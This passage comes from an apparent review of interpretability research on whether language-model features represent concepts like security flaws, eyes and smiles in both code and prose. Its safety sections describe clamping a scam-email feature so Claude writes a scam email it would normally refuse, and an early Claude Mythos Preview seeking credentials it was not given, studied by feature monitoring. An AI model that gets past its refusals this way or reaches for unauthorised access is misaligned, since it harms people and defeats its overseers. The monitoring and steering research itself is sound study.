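Templeton and colleagues say twice, in their introduction and in their discussion of safety, that a feature can respond to both abstract and concrete versions of an idea, and they use vulnerabilities as the example both times. In the second passage they attribute both responses to "the security vulnerability feature" without giving its number, but they almost certainly mean the unsafe code feature. They do not quote a passage of prose in either place.

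Templeton and colleagues see this as grounds for optimism about monitoring, though they describe the observation as very preliminary. If a dictionary's training text includes discussion of some danger, the features it learns might also detect real instances of that danger. This would be useful because people write about many dangers that have rarely or never occurred.

The vulnerability example doesn't really test this hope. The SAEs' training text included code as well as prose, as the many code features show, so the SAE could have learned the feature from both vulnerable programs and discussions of them. A proper test would train an SAE on prose alone and then run it on vulnerable code. The image results come closer to such a test, because the SAEs were not trained on images.

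A feature for scam emails, 34M/15460472, shows the same pattern within prose, responding both to scam emails and to discussion of them. Some of its strongest examples read like scam letters, including one that begins "Dear Sir/Madam" and introduces its author as an early adopter of bitcoin. In others, people talk about such messages, such as a chat participant who says something looks "spammy". When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. But scam emails and discussion of them are both in English and probably share much of their vocabulary, while a vulnerable program and an essay about vulnerabilities have much less in common on the surface.

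### How far the evidence goes

The results for the two features cover different combinations of input and output:

| Test | Unsafe code feature | Backdoor feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on code with the concept | Yes, and helps to separate it from secure code | Not reported |
| Fires on prose about the concept | Stated, without a quoted example | Yes, according to its description and label |
| Stays quiet on matched prose without the concept | Not reported | Not reported |
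| Fires on related images | People bypassing security measures | Hidden cameras and similar devices |
| Steering changes generated code | Buffer overflow and unreleased memory | A program with a labelled backdoor |
| Steering changes ordinary prose | Not reported | Not reported |

The unsafe code feature nearly meets the "same concept" grade in code, because the search that found it used secure code for contrast. In prose, it may be responding to the concept of unsafe code or only to computer security as a topic. Similarly, the backdoor feature might fire on any discussion of hacking. It partly meets the "same effect" grade, since steering it produced a relevant program, but nobody has published the corresponding result for prose. Both are plausible candidates for shared features, but neither has passed the tests.

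It would help a great deal to know how often the labels of the unsafe code and backdoor features fit when the features fire, and how often the features fire when their labels fit. Templeton and colleagues published neither measurement. For four simpler features, they measured how often the label fits when the feature fires by having Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label identifies the text cleanly). They found it harder to measure how often a feature fires when its label fits, and offer only a basic check, which showed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature still fires strongly on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several other languages.

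To show that a feature is shared, researchers would need both measurements for code and both for prose. One feature could fire on 90% of vulnerable programs and 90% of passages about vulnerabilities, while another could fire on 90% of the programs but only 10% of the passages. The published description, that the feature responds to both, would be true of either. The paper links features to pages of randomly sampled text that activates them, and a reader could count the code and prose there, but such a sample doesn't show how much relevant text the feature misses.

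We also don't know whether a simpler method would have found an equally good direction, because Templeton and colleagues didn't include either feature when they compared feature steering with directions found by simpler methods. Other researchers have since looked for security directions in open models, as a later section describes.

### What the features imply about danger

Templeton and colleagues caution against treating features like these as signs that a model is dangerous. They point out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The same distinction applies to insecure code, since a model could hardly warn a programmer about a vulnerability if it had no representation of vulnerabilities.

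*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes these features as unsurprising, since a model trained on varied text will have read about their subjects. It argues that their existence alone shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how dangerous models are, and that it is more interesting to ask when they activate. It also says that the work shows only that the features are plausibly useful for safety, not that they are useful in practice.

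*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes two ways its methods could mislead researchers. A dictionary might group or split concepts in a messy way, or a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest. The paper reports no evidence of either problem, but Anthropic has since reported a clear example of the second.

### Similar features in a 2026 system card

The example appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to a limited set of partners. A system card reports a developer's tests of a model. Researchers at Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through Mythos Preview and used its features to monitor training and study misbehaviour by early versions of the model. They mention a feature for "unsafe and risky code" and others associated with backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware. These features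 belong to a new dictionary for a different model, so they are distinct from the 2024 features.

The labels alone are little evidence of whether the features respond to both code and prose. In the episodes that Anthropic examined, the model switched between commands, code and English reasoning, but the researchers did not compare a feature's response across them. After flagging transcripts in which a monitored feature was unusually active, they discarded groups where the model was simply reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. At least some of the features must therefore fire on text about a concept as well as on conduct that involves it. Templeton and colleagues hoped for this breadth, but it also causes false alarms. In one transcript, features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired on a code comment that mentioned none of those things, so its wording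 can't explain the response.

The researchers also steered the "unsafe and risky code" feature in a case where the model had gone looking for credentials it had not been given. Suppressing the feature made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also reduced the misbehaviour, but the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the unwanted action more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

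In Claude 3 Sonnet, turning up the unsafe code feature made the model's code less safe. The models, dictionaries and prompts all differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that it is risky to infer a feature's general effect from one prompt. The refusals also come closest to the missing prose test, since turning up a feature named for code led the model to describe a task as unsafe in English. But the model was still judging a computing task, so it remains unknown whether the feature would affect an essay about security.

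Anthropic suggests that the feature carries a negative connotation as well as its literal content, and that at high strengths the connotation triggers a refusal. In support, the researchers compared the feature's direction with directions for emotions, extracted from stories about characters who feel them. The ten most similar emotions were all unpleasant and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. This links a feature named for code to directions that come from prose, but only weakly. The similarity for those three was only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

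## Features for eyes, mouths and animals in drawing code and in prose

A later Anthropic study tests features in both code and prose more fully than the 2024 work did, but it covers eyes, smiles and cats rather than security flaws.

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, studied two kinds of pictures made from text. SVG is a drawing language in which each line of code adds a shape, and ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, they found a feature that fires on the eyes in SVG and ASCII faces and on prose about eyes in several languages. Using SAEs trained on a middle layer, they found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats in models up to the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5.

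The study is an informal post, and its results are meant to be read like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. It presents examples but doesn't report how often the features fire correctly.

### Drawings without labels

A simple SVG face might look like this:

```xml
<svg width="120" height="120">
  <circle cx="60" cy="60" r="50" fill="gold"/>
  <circle cx="42" cy="48" r="6" fill="black"/>
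  <circle cx="78" cy="48" r="6" fill="black"/>
  <path d="M 38 74 Q 60 96 82 74" stroke="black" fill="none"/>
</svg>
```

The values `cx` and `cy` give the centre of a circle, measured from the top left corner, and `r` gives its radius. The first circle is the outline of the face and the next two are the eyes. The last line draws the mouth, a curve from (38, 74) to (82, 74) that bends towards (60, 96). The second number in each pair measures distance downwards, so the curve is lowest in the middle and forms a smile.

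An ASCII face does the same job with characters:

```
  _____
 /     \
|  @ @  |
|   ^   |
|  \_/  |
 \_____/
```

People and models often label drawing code with comments such as `<!-- left eye -->`. A feature that responds only to the word "eye" would fire on such a comment, and might keep firing on the circle after it. Tarng and colleagues had Claude generate the faces and then removed every comment and description, including any that identified the whole drawing as a face. The remaining SVG contains only numbers and words like "circle" and "fill". The eye feature therefore can't be a "same words" feature, the lowest of the four grades of sharing. It activates only if the model infers what a shape depicts from its size, its position and the shapes around it.

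Removing the labels doesn't rule out memory. A yellow disc with two black dots and a curve is a very common drawing. The model probably saw many labelled copies in training, so it could have learned that the second circle in this sequence goes with the word "eye". The more unusual drawings are better evidence. Tarng and colleagues found features for eyes, mouth, legs and head on a dog that a person had drawn by hand. They also tried a pelican riding a bicycle, which the programmer Simon Willison had popularized as a test of models' drawing ability. Features for the bike, wheels, feet, tail, eyes and mouth fired on the matching parts of the code, and one for soft or fluffy texture fired on the wings.

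A stricter control would move or rotate the whole drawing, which changes the coordinates but not what the picture shows. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?*, used this method to check whether models' answers about drawings stayed the same. Tarng and colleagues report only that changing colours and sizes had little effect on their features. Even this is not entirely clear, because they also say that the eye feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is sensitive to the colour of the circles, the width and height of the drawing, and the number of characters on each line of ASCII art. Perhaps such details matter only when little else indicates a face.

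Other tests confirm that models can work out what drawing code depicts. Qiu and colleagues asked 4,340 multiple-choice questions about 1,085 SVG drawings and showed the models only the code. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 67%, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, answered 82% of questions about colour correctly but only 38% of those about what the object was. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026) ran a similar test on 300 other drawings, and the best model answered 94% of the questions about meaning correctly. The questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but recent models can clearly identify the object from the code. Tarng and colleagues add evidence on whether a model represents that object with the same features it uses for prose, which these tests don't measure.

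### What has to come before an eye

Tarng and colleagues next varied what surrounded the eyes. An `@` on its own does not activate the eye feature, which is unsurprising, since most `@` signs are in email addresses. The feature fires once enough of a face appears above the eyes. An underscore, a forehead made of slashes and two `@` signs were enough in ASCII art, as was one circle for the outline of the face in SVG.

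They then gave the model a complete face, with yellow fill, but moved the eyes above the rest of the drawing, and the response disappeared. A feature can't respond to later text, so the face below the eyes could not affect the response at the eyes. This makes the test another version of the `@` on its own, so it doesn't show that a whole face is not enough when the parts come in the wrong order.

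Moving the lines also changes the picture, because later shapes in an SVG cover earlier ones, as *Structural Evaluation Metrics for SVG Generation via Leave-One-Out Analysis* (2026) explains. In the face above, moving the two black circles to the top of the code would hide them behind the gold disc, and a person would see no eyes either. A better test would leave the disc unfilled, so that the eyes stay visible wherever their code is. Researchers could then ask the model at the end what the first circle depicts, and check whether the eye feature fires while it answers.

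The experiments with a dog, which used the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before its training as an assistant), are more informative. Four lines of the drawing code define the dog's eyes and pupils. When Tarng and colleagues rearranged these lines, only the circle they moved to the very top of the code, above the dog's torso, stopped activating the eye feature. So the feature can respond when the preceding code draws only part of an animal, without the outline of a face.

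The feature also fired on the dog's ears and nose, though its strongest activations were on eyes. It seems to track whether a shape could be an eye, given the drawing so far. Tarng and colleagues compare this to people seeing faces in clouds.

A feature for mouths and lips shows the same thing more clearly. In the original code, it fired most on the left jowl, one of the curves that form the dog's mouth. It also fired a little at the start of the line for the tail, but stopped when the numbers describing the tail's shape began. Tarng and colleagues then moved the mouth and tail curves away from the eyes, some to the top of the file and some to the bottom. After the move, the feature fired most on the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle, and kept firing on the bell.

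They leave open whether this happened because the collar looks like a mouth or because it is close to the eyes, either in the code or in the picture. These explanations would be fairly easy to separate. Making the collar a blue square would test whether its appearance matters. Changing its coordinates would move it in the picture but not in the code, and moving its line would do the reverse, provided no other shape overlaps it.

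The hand-drawn dog gave a similar result. Its code originally drew the nose before the eyes, and no nose feature fired. When the researchers moved the nose after the eyes, a nose feature fired.

The same line of code can therefore activate a feature or not, depending on what comes before it. This is strong evidence that the features don't simply respond to small circles or red shapes. But it also means that they depend partly on how the code is written. The nose feature can fire on one program but not on another that draws the same dog with its lines in a different order.

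### Detecting a thing and producing it

A feature that fires on a smile need not help the model draw one. Tarng and colleagues distinguish perceptual features, which fire on tokens that depict or mention a thing, from what they call motor neurons, after the nerve cells that drive muscles. Despite the name, these are SAE features and not single neurons. A motor feature pushes the model towards a word. One way to find that word is to multiply the feature's direction $d_i$ by the matrix $W_U$ that converts the model's final vectors into logits:

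$$\ell_i = W_U\, d_i$$

The largest entries in $\ell_i$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most. For one feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5, these tokens relate to "smile", and the feature fires on tokens that "smile" usually follows. Tarng and colleagues call this feature "say smile". It also fires in the ASCII face, just before the mouth.

To see whether such features affect drawings, they gave the base model the code for a plain yellow smiley, again without labels, and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model copied the face, with the smile a little lower. Turning the "say smile" feature down far enough made the model draw a frown, and turning it down about half as much made it draw a straight mouth. Making the same changes in the SVG example above would take editing only one number. Replacing 96 with 74 straightens the mouth, and replacing it with 52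 turns it upside down. Turning the feature down also produced a frown in ASCII art.

Turning up a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle to the drawing, and a "say wrinkles" feature added wrinkles. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Visual Features Across Modalities*, describes pictures of the other results, including a pink unicorn with a yellow horn, an owl and a lion. The "eye" feature led the model to replace the face with a white circle containing one large black pupil.

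Tarng and colleagues chose which features to steer by finding ones that were active on plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats, so the experiment directly tests transfer from prose to code. But words in the code may have guided the drawing, as variable names may have in the backdoor experiment. A model with its "say cat" feature turned up might write `<!-- cat ears -->` and then draw what the comment describes. Tarng and colleagues describe the pictures but don't discuss whether the steered code contained such comments. Preventing the model from writing comments or names would show whether the drawings depend on them.

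If the effect holds up, the "say smile" feature does more than its name suggests. The mouth in an SVG consists of coordinates, so a feature that only made the word "smile" more likely would not bend the curve. Later layers would have to use the feature to make certain numbers more likely. Anyone can judge whether the change fits the word by looking at the picture, which is not possible with most code.

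Motor features worked better for steering than perceptual features did, according to Tarng and colleagues, though they give no figures. Arad and colleagues had measured a similar difference in prose, between what they call output and input features. Their input score is the share of the tokens a feature fires on most strongly that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. For the output score, they turn the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how far one of those 20 tokens rises, using

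$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the best-placed token among the 20, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. If steering takes "hair" from almost no chance to the top of the list with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

Arad and colleagues then steered the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and rated its output for fluency, presence of the concept and adherence to the instruction. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they claim is relative to lower scores that other researchers had reported for SAEs. In that earlier work, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*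 (2025) also reports a gap between how interpretable SAE features are and how useful they are for steering, across several model sizes and SAE designs.

Searching for features that fire on code with security flaws will tend to find detectors, and increasing a detector's activation may have little effect on the model's output.

### How strong the case is

The "say smile" feature is the best single candidate. It fires in ASCII art and in the SVG dog, its direction promotes a word in prose, and turning it down changes the mouth in both kinds of drawing. This evidence is close to the "same effect" grade, with the reservation about comments. The eye feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku has the clearest evidence for the "same concept" grade, because it fires on unlabelled drawings and on prose, but not on the same shapes without the right context. The two features come from different models, and neither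 has passed every test.

The controls are also much better for drawings than for prose. Tarng and colleagues don't report whether the eye feature activates on a paragraph about noses, or on a description of a face that doesn't mention the eyes. If it activates on both, it may represent faces more generally, which would also help explain its response to the dog's ears and nose. A good additional control for drawings would be two small circles that aren't part of an animal, such as the buttons on a coat.

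The post also has a selection problem, because the researchers looked for features that fit, presented examples that worked, and don't say how many concepts or drawings they tried without success. It therefore shows that some features come close to being shared, but not that most features for visible objects do.

They also did not investigate how the model gets from characters and coordinates to "eye". *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku performs a simpler visual task, deciding when to break a line of text, and found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts since the last line break. Similar features could help the model line up the two sides of an ASCII face, but nobody has traced the connection.

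### From an eye to a security flaw

The context tests are the most encouraging part of the study for more abstract concepts. A security flaw often depends on how one line relates to an earlier one, just as a circle becomes an eye only after an outline or a torso. These two programs end with the same line:

```python
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

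```python
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE active = 1"
cursor.execute(query)
```

If a visitor supplies `name`, only the first program is open to SQL injection. A feature for the flaw could fire on the last line of the first program but not on the identical line of the second. The eye feature shows that SAE features can depend on context in this way.

Other parts of the result may not carry over to security features. An SVG face and a sentence about eyes both only represent eyes, whereas vulnerable code contains the flaw that prose describes. Code for an eye is also something added to the drawing, but many flaws are omissions, such as a missing check, which the model can't detect until it has read past every place where the check could have been. Finally, a loose match like the collar is harmless in a drawing, but in a security feature it would be a false alarm.

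Tarng and colleagues ask whether similar features exist for more abstract qualities, such as artistic style. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes another method, the Jacobian lens, which provides some evidence about errors. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later, averaged over a thousand varied texts. These directions all relate to producing words, much like motor features, but finding them doesn't require an SAE. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the lens showed "ERROR". In another example, it showed that the model had recognised an image of a face.

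So a direction that researchers defined by its effect on a word was active on code that did not contain the word. This fits a shared concept, but it is only one bug, and "ERROR" might reflect an error message that the model expected the program to print. The thousand texts also resemble the model's training data, so they presumably include code as well as prose. Security flaws are harder to test because the basic lens covers only single tokens, and the names of many flaws, such as "buffer overflow", take several. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "injection" did appear when Claude Opus 4.5 read fake search results meant to manipulate it. Running the lens on flawed and repaired versions of a database query would show whether the same word appears for an injection flaw in code.

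## Whole hidden states and single neurons: how close code comes to English inside a model

Most of the features described so far came from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so the evidence depends on which directions the autoencoder happened to learn. Other researchers work without a dictionary, comparing whole hidden states (the residual-stream vector at one token after one layer) or looking at single neurons. These studies test whether a model represents code and English in a common space or keeps code in a separate part of its activations. This question is broader than whether a model represents a particular concept, such as a security flaw, in both, and shared features depend on there being a common space.

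### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model's middle layers place inputs with the same meaning near each other, whatever their form. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that a central hub in the brain combines information from regions for sight, hearing and other senses. In a model, the early layers would convert each input into a common space, the middle layers would process it there, and the last layers would convert the result back into Chinese, Python or whatever the text requires.

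Their first test compares matched and unmatched pairs. If $h(x)$ is the hidden state for input $x$ at some layer, the test is whether

$$\cos\big(h(x),\,h(y)\big) > \cos\big(h(x),\,h(u)\big)$$

where $y$ has the same meaning as $x$ in another form, and $u$ has the same form as $y$ but an unrelated meaning. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, matched pairs were closer than unmatched ones, most clearly in the middle layers.

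The second test uses the logit lens, a method that a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Normally only the last layer's vector is multiplied by $W_U$, the matrix that produces the logits. The logit lens treats a middle layer $\ell$ as if it were the last:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,h_\ell)$$

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, so $p_\ell$ is a prediction of the next token, made early. The test is whether an English word for the continuation gets a higher probability than the token that actually comes next:

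$$p_\ell(\text{English continuation}) > p_\ell(\text{actual next token})$$

When Llama-3, an open model from Meta, processed Chinese text, the English word ranked above the Chinese one from about layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the model.

Training only optimizes a model's final vector to be readable with the logit lens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that readings from earlier layers can be poorly calibrated, and *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highly in the middle layers. The model may also rely on information that never shows up as a top word. The logit lens is therefore decent evidence that a vector contains something, but weak evidence that the model uses it.

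### English words inside Python programs

Wu and colleagues ran only the second test on code. They found it difficult to obtain English and Python texts with equivalent meanings. In a footnote, they say that the correspondence between a function and its specification was often too abstract and inexact to produce similar representations, but they give no figures. Such pairs are close to the kind that matters most here, so this is a notable gap in the evidence for a hub that includes code.

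The second test used Llama-2, an older Meta model, and the 974 short Python programs in the MBPP benchmark. In the middle layers, the model often predicted the continuation in free-form English that would not be valid Python. For example, one program loops over a list of numbers and then starts a second loop over the same list. The real code continues with `if idx != idx2`, which skips the case where both loops are at the same element. The top word in the middle layers was "except", as in "for each element except this one".

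They then checked two patterns systematically. In a list such as `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`, an English speaker would say "and" before the last item. At 6,923 commas inside lists, the middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than the token that came next, and the final layers reversed this. "And" also beat "or" and "not". All three are Python keywords, but Python does not allow `and` directly after a comma, so the prediction fits English grammar better than Python's.

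A simpler explanation is that "and" often follows a comma in English, and code uses the same comma symbol. A middle layer might reflect only that association, without representing the list as a list. Comparing these commas with commas elsewhere in code, where "and" would make no sense, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The second pattern concerns function arguments. Wu and colleagues call the arguments of Python's `range` function `start`, `end` and `step`, but a programmer writes values, as in `range(2, 10)`. Just before each of 540 arguments, hidden states in the early and middle layers were closer to the argument's name than to its value. Wu and colleagues dropped cases where the name and the value were the same word, which removes the most obvious form of overlap. But the names come from programming, and for functions defined in the same program, the name had already appeared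 in the definition, so the model could have picked it up there.

### Steering code with English words

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues also intervened on code, again with `range`. In Python, `range(10)` and `range(0, 10)` produce the same numbers. The researchers took 159 calls of the shorter form and tried to make Llama-2 write the longer one. They steered the model at the opening bracket, in layer 17, along $w_{\text{start}} - w_{\text{end}}$, the difference between the rows of $W_U$ for the English words "start" and "end". At the most effective steering strength, the model wrote `range(0, ...)` in 67% of cases.

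This is better evidence than the logit lens, because changing the hidden state altered the output. The model also wrote "0", not "start", so the added vector did more than promote its own word. But "start" is also common in code. Programmers often write `start = 0`, and a link between those two tokens in code could produce the same result. Wu and colleagues don't report what happens with a pair of unrelated words. Both forms of the call do the same thing, so the experiment changed how the model wrote the program but not what the program computes.

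Their arithmetic experiment is more convincing on this point. Given "4=1+", both Llama models would normally write "3". Wu and colleagues added a vector computed from English sentences about numbers, which lowered the next number by one. In over 90% of cases at the best strength, the model wrote the smaller number and then corrected the sum, giving "4=1+2+1". The later layers must have calculated with the changed number, so the vector taken from English changed the calculation as well as the text. The test used equations, which are a formal notation but not programs.

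### Eleven programming languages and English

Wu and colleagues studied one programming language in a few targeted cases. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) covered more languages in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*. They used two Meta models, the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B, which had extra training on code. They gave each model four examples of code translated from one programming language to another, then a fifth program to translate. At each layer, they took the ten most likely tokens under the logit lens and checked them against an English dictionary and the keywords of 22 programming languages.

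In the first half of the layers, almost nothing had a noticeable probability. From around layer 15 of 32, the probabilities of English words and programming keywords rose sharply, with English ahead, then fell near the end as the correct token overtook them. In one example, CodeLlama was translating a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots, as in `0..10`. Before the dots, the likely tokens in the middle layers included words such as "range", "until" and "interval".

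The dots contain no English, so the model was not copying a word from the code it had to write. But "range" and "until" are also keywords or built-in names in other programming languages, such as Python and Ruby. This ambiguity recurs in the results. In the second half of CodeLlama's layers, more and more of the English words near the top of the list were also programming keywords. An English dictionary is also far longer than any list of keywords, so more tokens will count as English whatever the model is doing.

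### Neurons that serve one language

Kargaran and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to English or to one of eleven languages: C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. They ran up to 50,000 code files or Wikipedia articles per language through each model and recorded how often each neuron was active. After scaling a neuron's rates so that they add up to 1 across the languages, they computed the entropy

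$$-\sum_z p_z \log p_z$$

where $p_z$ is the scaled rate for language $z$. A neuron that fires about equally on everything has high entropy, while one that fires almost only on Rust has an entropy near zero. They then switched off the low-entropy neurons to see which language suffered.

Most of these neurons were in the first five layers, with a smaller group around layers 18 to 22. Neurons specific to one programming language were mainly in the last three layers, where the model has to produce the right syntax. In Llama 3.1, the method could not isolate effective neurons for C# and Java, or for C++ and HTML. Switching off the supposed C# neurons did not clearly hurt C# more than other languages. In CodeLlama, the method clearly isolated neurons only for English.

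That last result shows that the model has neurons that matter for English and not much for code, but it is little evidence against a common space. The method selects neurons that fire on few languages, so it would exclude a neuron that represents the same concept in code and prose.

The failures for Java and C# may also come from the method. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tried the same entropy measure on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the "Python neurons" it identified reduced the model's success at writing Python by only 7.7%, but its success at JavaScript by 36.4%. They replaced the measure with one that multiplies a neuron's activation by the sensitivity of the model's loss to that activation. Removing the Go neurons it found cut the share of Go problems solved from 34.8% to 4.3% and barely affected Python. The new measure also isolated Java neurons,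 though less sharply. Its Python neurons were still not exclusive to Python, because removing them cut success at JavaScript by 77.6%.

Larger models also show a division between code and some kinds of language processing. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Tasks that required predicting a program's output shared neurons with arithmetic and logic tasks, but mostly not with tasks about grammar and word meaning. Disabling the neurons for one of those language tasks reduced accuracy on the others by 20.4%, but reduced accuracy on non-language tasks by less than 0.5%.

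This rules out the possibility that the model simply translates code into English and then processes it as English. But it fits the hub hypothesis better than it first appears to, because arithmetic tasks drew on the same neurons across different formats, which included "132 - 129 =" and the same kind of problem written out in words. The required calculation seems to have mattered more than the notation. However, Han and colleagues did not give the models the same concept as both a program and a prose description.

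### Concept layers

Yin and colleagues also looked for layers that represent what a program does independently of how someone wrote it. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model trained for code, and made two comparisons. In the first, they replaced the names of variables with random strings and kept only functions that still passed their tests. A pair might look like this:

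```python
def total(prices, tax):
    return sum(prices) * (1 + tax)

def total(q7w, zk3):
    return sum(q7w) * (1 + zk3)
```

In the second comparison, they used functions that solve the same problem in different languages, such as Python and Java. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens in each function and measured the cosine between the two averages. In both comparisons, similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen. A simple classifier was also worst at recovering details of syntax within those ranges, at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen. Yin and colleagues call these ranges the concept layers.

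A weakness of the similarity scores is that they cover only matched pairs. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) found that even randomly paired programs had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the layer and on which of three code models was used. Hidden states mostly point in a similar direction, so a high cosine similarity alone doesn't show that two programs share a meaning.

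Yin and colleagues' test of clone detection avoids this problem because it includes pairs that do not match. They judged whether two pieces of code do the same thing using only the cosine between their hidden states. Performance peaked inside the concept layers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed clones and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.82 for Llama and about 0.86 for Qwen. Asking the models directly gave 0.68 and 0.77, respectively. Diera and colleagues also subtracted the average hidden state, which removes the common direction, and still found that solutions to the same problem in different languages were closer than solutions to different problems.

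So there is fairly good evidence that middle layers represent what code does across programming languages, but it does not extend to prose, because every comparison was between code and code. In Llama 3.1 8B, the concept layers, where equivalent programs look most alike, end at about the point where Kargaran and colleagues began to see English words with the logit lens. If both results are right, the common representation may be something other than English, or the lens may fail to read it that early.

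### How much of this is vocabulary?

In *Synthetic Semantic Supervision for Contrastive Code Representation Learning in Small Transformers* (2026), human-written descriptions of functions share about 23% of their vocabulary with the names in the code, compared with about 5% for descriptions that a language model wrote to state the function's purpose. Names influence how models interpret code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that when a program's names come from a different program, models' answers lean towards that other program more than expected by chance.

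Code might therefore lie near English in a model only because the two share words. Several of the results above do not rule this out. The programs that Kargaran and colleagues compared across languages use the same variable names, which could account for part of the similarity. Yin and colleagues replaced the variable names in their renaming test but left keywords and library functions such as `sum`. They also did not rename variables before comparing Python with Java.

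Diera and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They compared solutions to programming problems in eleven languages with English descriptions of such problems, after subtracting the average vector and choosing programs of similar length. Without the length control, a programming language's closeness to English in one model depended almost entirely on how long its programs were, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96. With both controls, Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English. Java shares the most words with the English descriptions but ranked near the bottom, even after they discounted common English words and programming keywords.

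Shared words therefore don't explain which programming languages lie nearest to English. But this comparison paired programs with randomly chosen descriptions, so it measures how much Ruby in general resembles English in general, not whether a program lies near its own description.

A separate retrieval test did use matching pairs. The task was to find the solution to an English problem description among 100 programs by comparing hidden states, after rotating both sets of vectors to fit the space of a third language. The score is the average of one divided by the correct program's rank, so a program that always ranked tenth would score 0.1. Random ordering would score about 0.05. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.14, depending on the third language, compared with 0.19 to 0.22 for matching code with code. These scores are better than chance but poor, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues'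 remark about functions and their specifications. The task is made harder by the fact that descriptions of competition problems contain much besides the algorithm.

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) studied single neurons by keeping a word the same and changing its role. The word `for`, for example, can start a loop or appear in a comment, quoted text or a variable name. In two code models, only 7% and 10% of the neurons active for a Python construct were specific to its role in the program. The rest were also active when the word appeared elsewhere. For Rust, the role-specific share was about 20% in both models. The word itself therefore seems to account for much of the activity. But in the later layers of one model, nearly every neuron counts as active even at the strictest of the three thresholds Wilam tried, so the measure guarantees some overlap.

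Wu and colleagues ran the best control for vocabulary, using formal descriptions of sentences that look somewhat like code. "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" becomes a list of statements such as `sell.agent(x1, Eleanor)` and `sell.recipient(x1, Evelyn)`. For the unmatched version, they swapped the two names, which changed the meaning but kept all the same words. The correct version was still closer to the sentence in most of the models they tested, although BLOOM, the weakest, did little better than chance. Shared vocabulary alone therefore doesn't explain the similarity for this notation, but nobody in these studies ran the equivalent test on programs and prose.

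### Why near states need not share a feature

Even a perfect answer to the vocabulary objection would leave a gap, because a hidden state combines many features. Suppose that the state for the login code with the SQL injection flaw has strength 3 for databases, 3 for logins, 2 for Python and 1 for the flaw, all at right angles to one another. The state for a sentence about a safe login page has 3 for databases, 3 for logins, 2 for English prose and nothing for the flaw. The cosine between them is

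$$\frac{3\cdot 3 + 3\cdot 3}{\sqrt{23}\,\sqrt{22}} \approx 0.80$$

If the sentence described the flaw with the same strength of 1, the cosine would rise only to 19/23, or about 0.83. An unrelated sentence about cooking would have a cosine near 0, so the sentence about the code would easily pass the test for matched pairs whether or not it described the flaw. In terms of the four grades, the test can show that code and prose share a topic, but hardly that they share a concept.

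Two states can also look unrelated even though they share the feature in question. If the features for Python and for English prose each had strength 6, and the flaw, with strength 1, were the only feature they shared, the cosine would be 1/37, or about 0.03. The poor results for matching descriptions to programs are therefore only weak evidence against shared features.

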